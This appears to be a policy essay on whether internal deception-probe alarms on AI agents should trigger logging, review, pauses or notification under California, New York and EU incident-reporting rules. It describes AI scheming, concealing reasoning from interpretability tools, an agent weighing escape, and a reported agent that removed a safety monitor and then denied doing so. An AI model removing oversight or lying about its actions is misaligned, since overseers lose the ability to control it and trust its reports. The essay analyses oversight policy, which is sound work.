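Many people involved in writing these rules wanted reporting to depend on actual harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", in part by limiting certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The committee does not attribute this change to any one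 opponent.

But the legislature kept the deception clause, so even the narrowed law does not always require harm. That clause does require the model to have done something, whereas a probe can raise an alarm without any action by the model. An agent that sets off a probe by considering an escape and then rejects the idea has behaved as its developer wanted, and a duty to report every such case would fill the authority's records with correct behaviour.

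That is a convincing objection to notification but a much weaker one to review, because review is how the developer finds out whether the agent rejected the escape or concealed it.

### Readings that outsiders cannot check

An authority that received a probe score would need the model, the full context, the probe and its error rates to judge what the score meant. The reporting forms are not designed to collect this information. California and New York require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. For the EU code, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists details such as the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events and the root cause. In the coding agent's case, the developer would have no harm or affected parties to name,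 and none of these lists specifically requires the monitor's false positive rate.

Gomez and colleagues argue that an escalation rule can work only if someone holds the necessary data and everyone defines the event the same way. Probe scores have problems with both requirements. The developer usually has the activations, but the authority does not. Two companies may also use the name "deception probe" for classifiers with different training labels and thresholds, so a score of 0.9 from one is not comparable with 0.9 from the other.

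Developers could solve part of this problem by preserving the evidence and letting an independent evaluator recompute the score at the developer's premises. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach did not have that much access. Transcripts have a similar weakness, because developers control access to them and can leave things out. But an authority that receives a transcript can at least read it without the model or a probe.

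### Whether reporting would discourage measurement

Reporting deadlines in California and New York depend on what the developer discovers or learns. If a high probe score alone required a report, a developer with sensitive probes might have to file thousands of reports, while one without probes would have nothing to disclose. Developers could comply most easily by raising the threshold or switching the probe off.

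Protecting companies that report would weaken this incentive. California and New York exempt critical safety incident reports from their public-records laws, and signatories to the EU code recognise that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". Confidentiality makes reporting less embarrassing but does less to reduce the work that follows, since officials can pass the reports to other parts of government and a company may still face a long investigation.

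Requiring monitoring whatever the results would be more effective, because developers could not avoid the duty by not looking. SB 53 is already a step towards this. Large developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer could include in these summaries the number of probe alarms and the share that investigators confirmed, without treating each alarm as an incident.

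Reporting requirements might discourage developers from measuring internal signals, but the laws are too new to show whether they do. Every year from January 2027, California must publish anonymised information on the reports it has reviewed. This may show how often developers use the deception clause, but not how many probes companies chose not to build.

### Indicators and indications

Intelligence analysts distinguish between a potential indicator, a sign that would suggest a threat is developing, and an actual indication, documented evidence that the sign has appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this distinction to loss of control, when people can no longer prevent or reverse an AI system's unwanted actions.

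The institute proposes seven potential indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, gradual drift in a model's behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation, where a model competently pursues a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation. Since deception is on the list, the coding agent's high score is a lead that might produce an indication. The score becomes an indication when investigators can document that the agent deceived someone.

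An unexplained probe alarm would not move a developer up the institute's warning scale. Level 0 is normal operation. Level 1 requires indications in research or controlled tests, level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm, and level 5 means that control mechanisms have fundamentally failed. If investigators reproduced the agent's lie in a controlled test, it would count towards level 1, and if they established that the agent had lied during real work, it would count towards level 2.

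The distinction is hardest to apply to scheming, which the institute defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned. A competent schemer's outputs should look normal, so if only outputs could count as documentation, developers might not record any sign of scheming until the plan failed or succeeded. Internal evidence could reasonably count if the probe had worked on models known to scheme and an independent method supported the reading. This evidence would still be fallible, since the institute lists concealing reasoning from interpretability tools among the behaviours that research has found in AI systems.

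The institute also argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. That supports spending money on monitors and preparing a response, but it doesn't justify the same response to every alarm with a 5% chance of being right. The right response also depends on what the alarm is about and what would be lost by stopping the agent.

### Matching the response to the evidence

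The table gives developers an option between ignoring an internal signal and declaring an incident. This option applies to signals of specific misconduct, such as deception, but not to signals of general uncertainty, which are weaker evidence.

| Evidence | Log | Review | Pause | Notify an authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal signal only | Yes | Yes, if strong or repeated | **Disputed:** briefly, before an action that is hard to reverse | No |
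| Output only | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a safeguard may have failed | **Disputed:** yes, for a few severe events |
| Both | Yes | Yes, urgently | Yes, unless investigators can quickly explain the alarm | **Disputed:** yes, for the same severe events |
| Confirmed harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the harm could continue or recur | **Disputed:** yes, above a severity threshold |

Developers differ on whether an internal signal alone should interrupt anything. The Gemini cascade can classify a prompt as misuse on a probe score alone, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems have a language model read the text before they block an exchange or page anyone. These choices are easier to reconcile when we consider how much disruption an error causes. Wrongly rejecting one prompt inconveniences one user, while wrongly stopping a training run can delay a whole team. A short automatic hold on a dangerous command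 is closer to rejecting a prompt.

The dispute over whether to notify when no harm has occurred is clearest when someone steals a model's weights. Gomez and colleagues would escalate the theft immediately, and New York's original bill would have counted it as an incident if it demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act count it only if it results in death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues have the better argument, because the theft is an observable event and the developer may never see what the thief does with the weights.

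Internal and external evidence together may help a developer decide whether the deception clause applies. When a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor in October and later denied it, the record could show that the denial was false. A high score from a well-tested deception probe would have made it less likely that the denial was an honest mistake. The developer would still have had to judge whether the episode materially increased catastrophic risk, which neither the record nor the probe measures.

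Even confirmed harm does not always lead to a report. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls below California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. They contrast these thresholds with the EU's rules for financial firms, under which severity depends partly on whether a failure affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. An internal signal does not affect whether a harm crosses such a threshold. But it may help the developer explain why the harm occurred, and signatories to the EU code must include a root-cause analysis in their reports.
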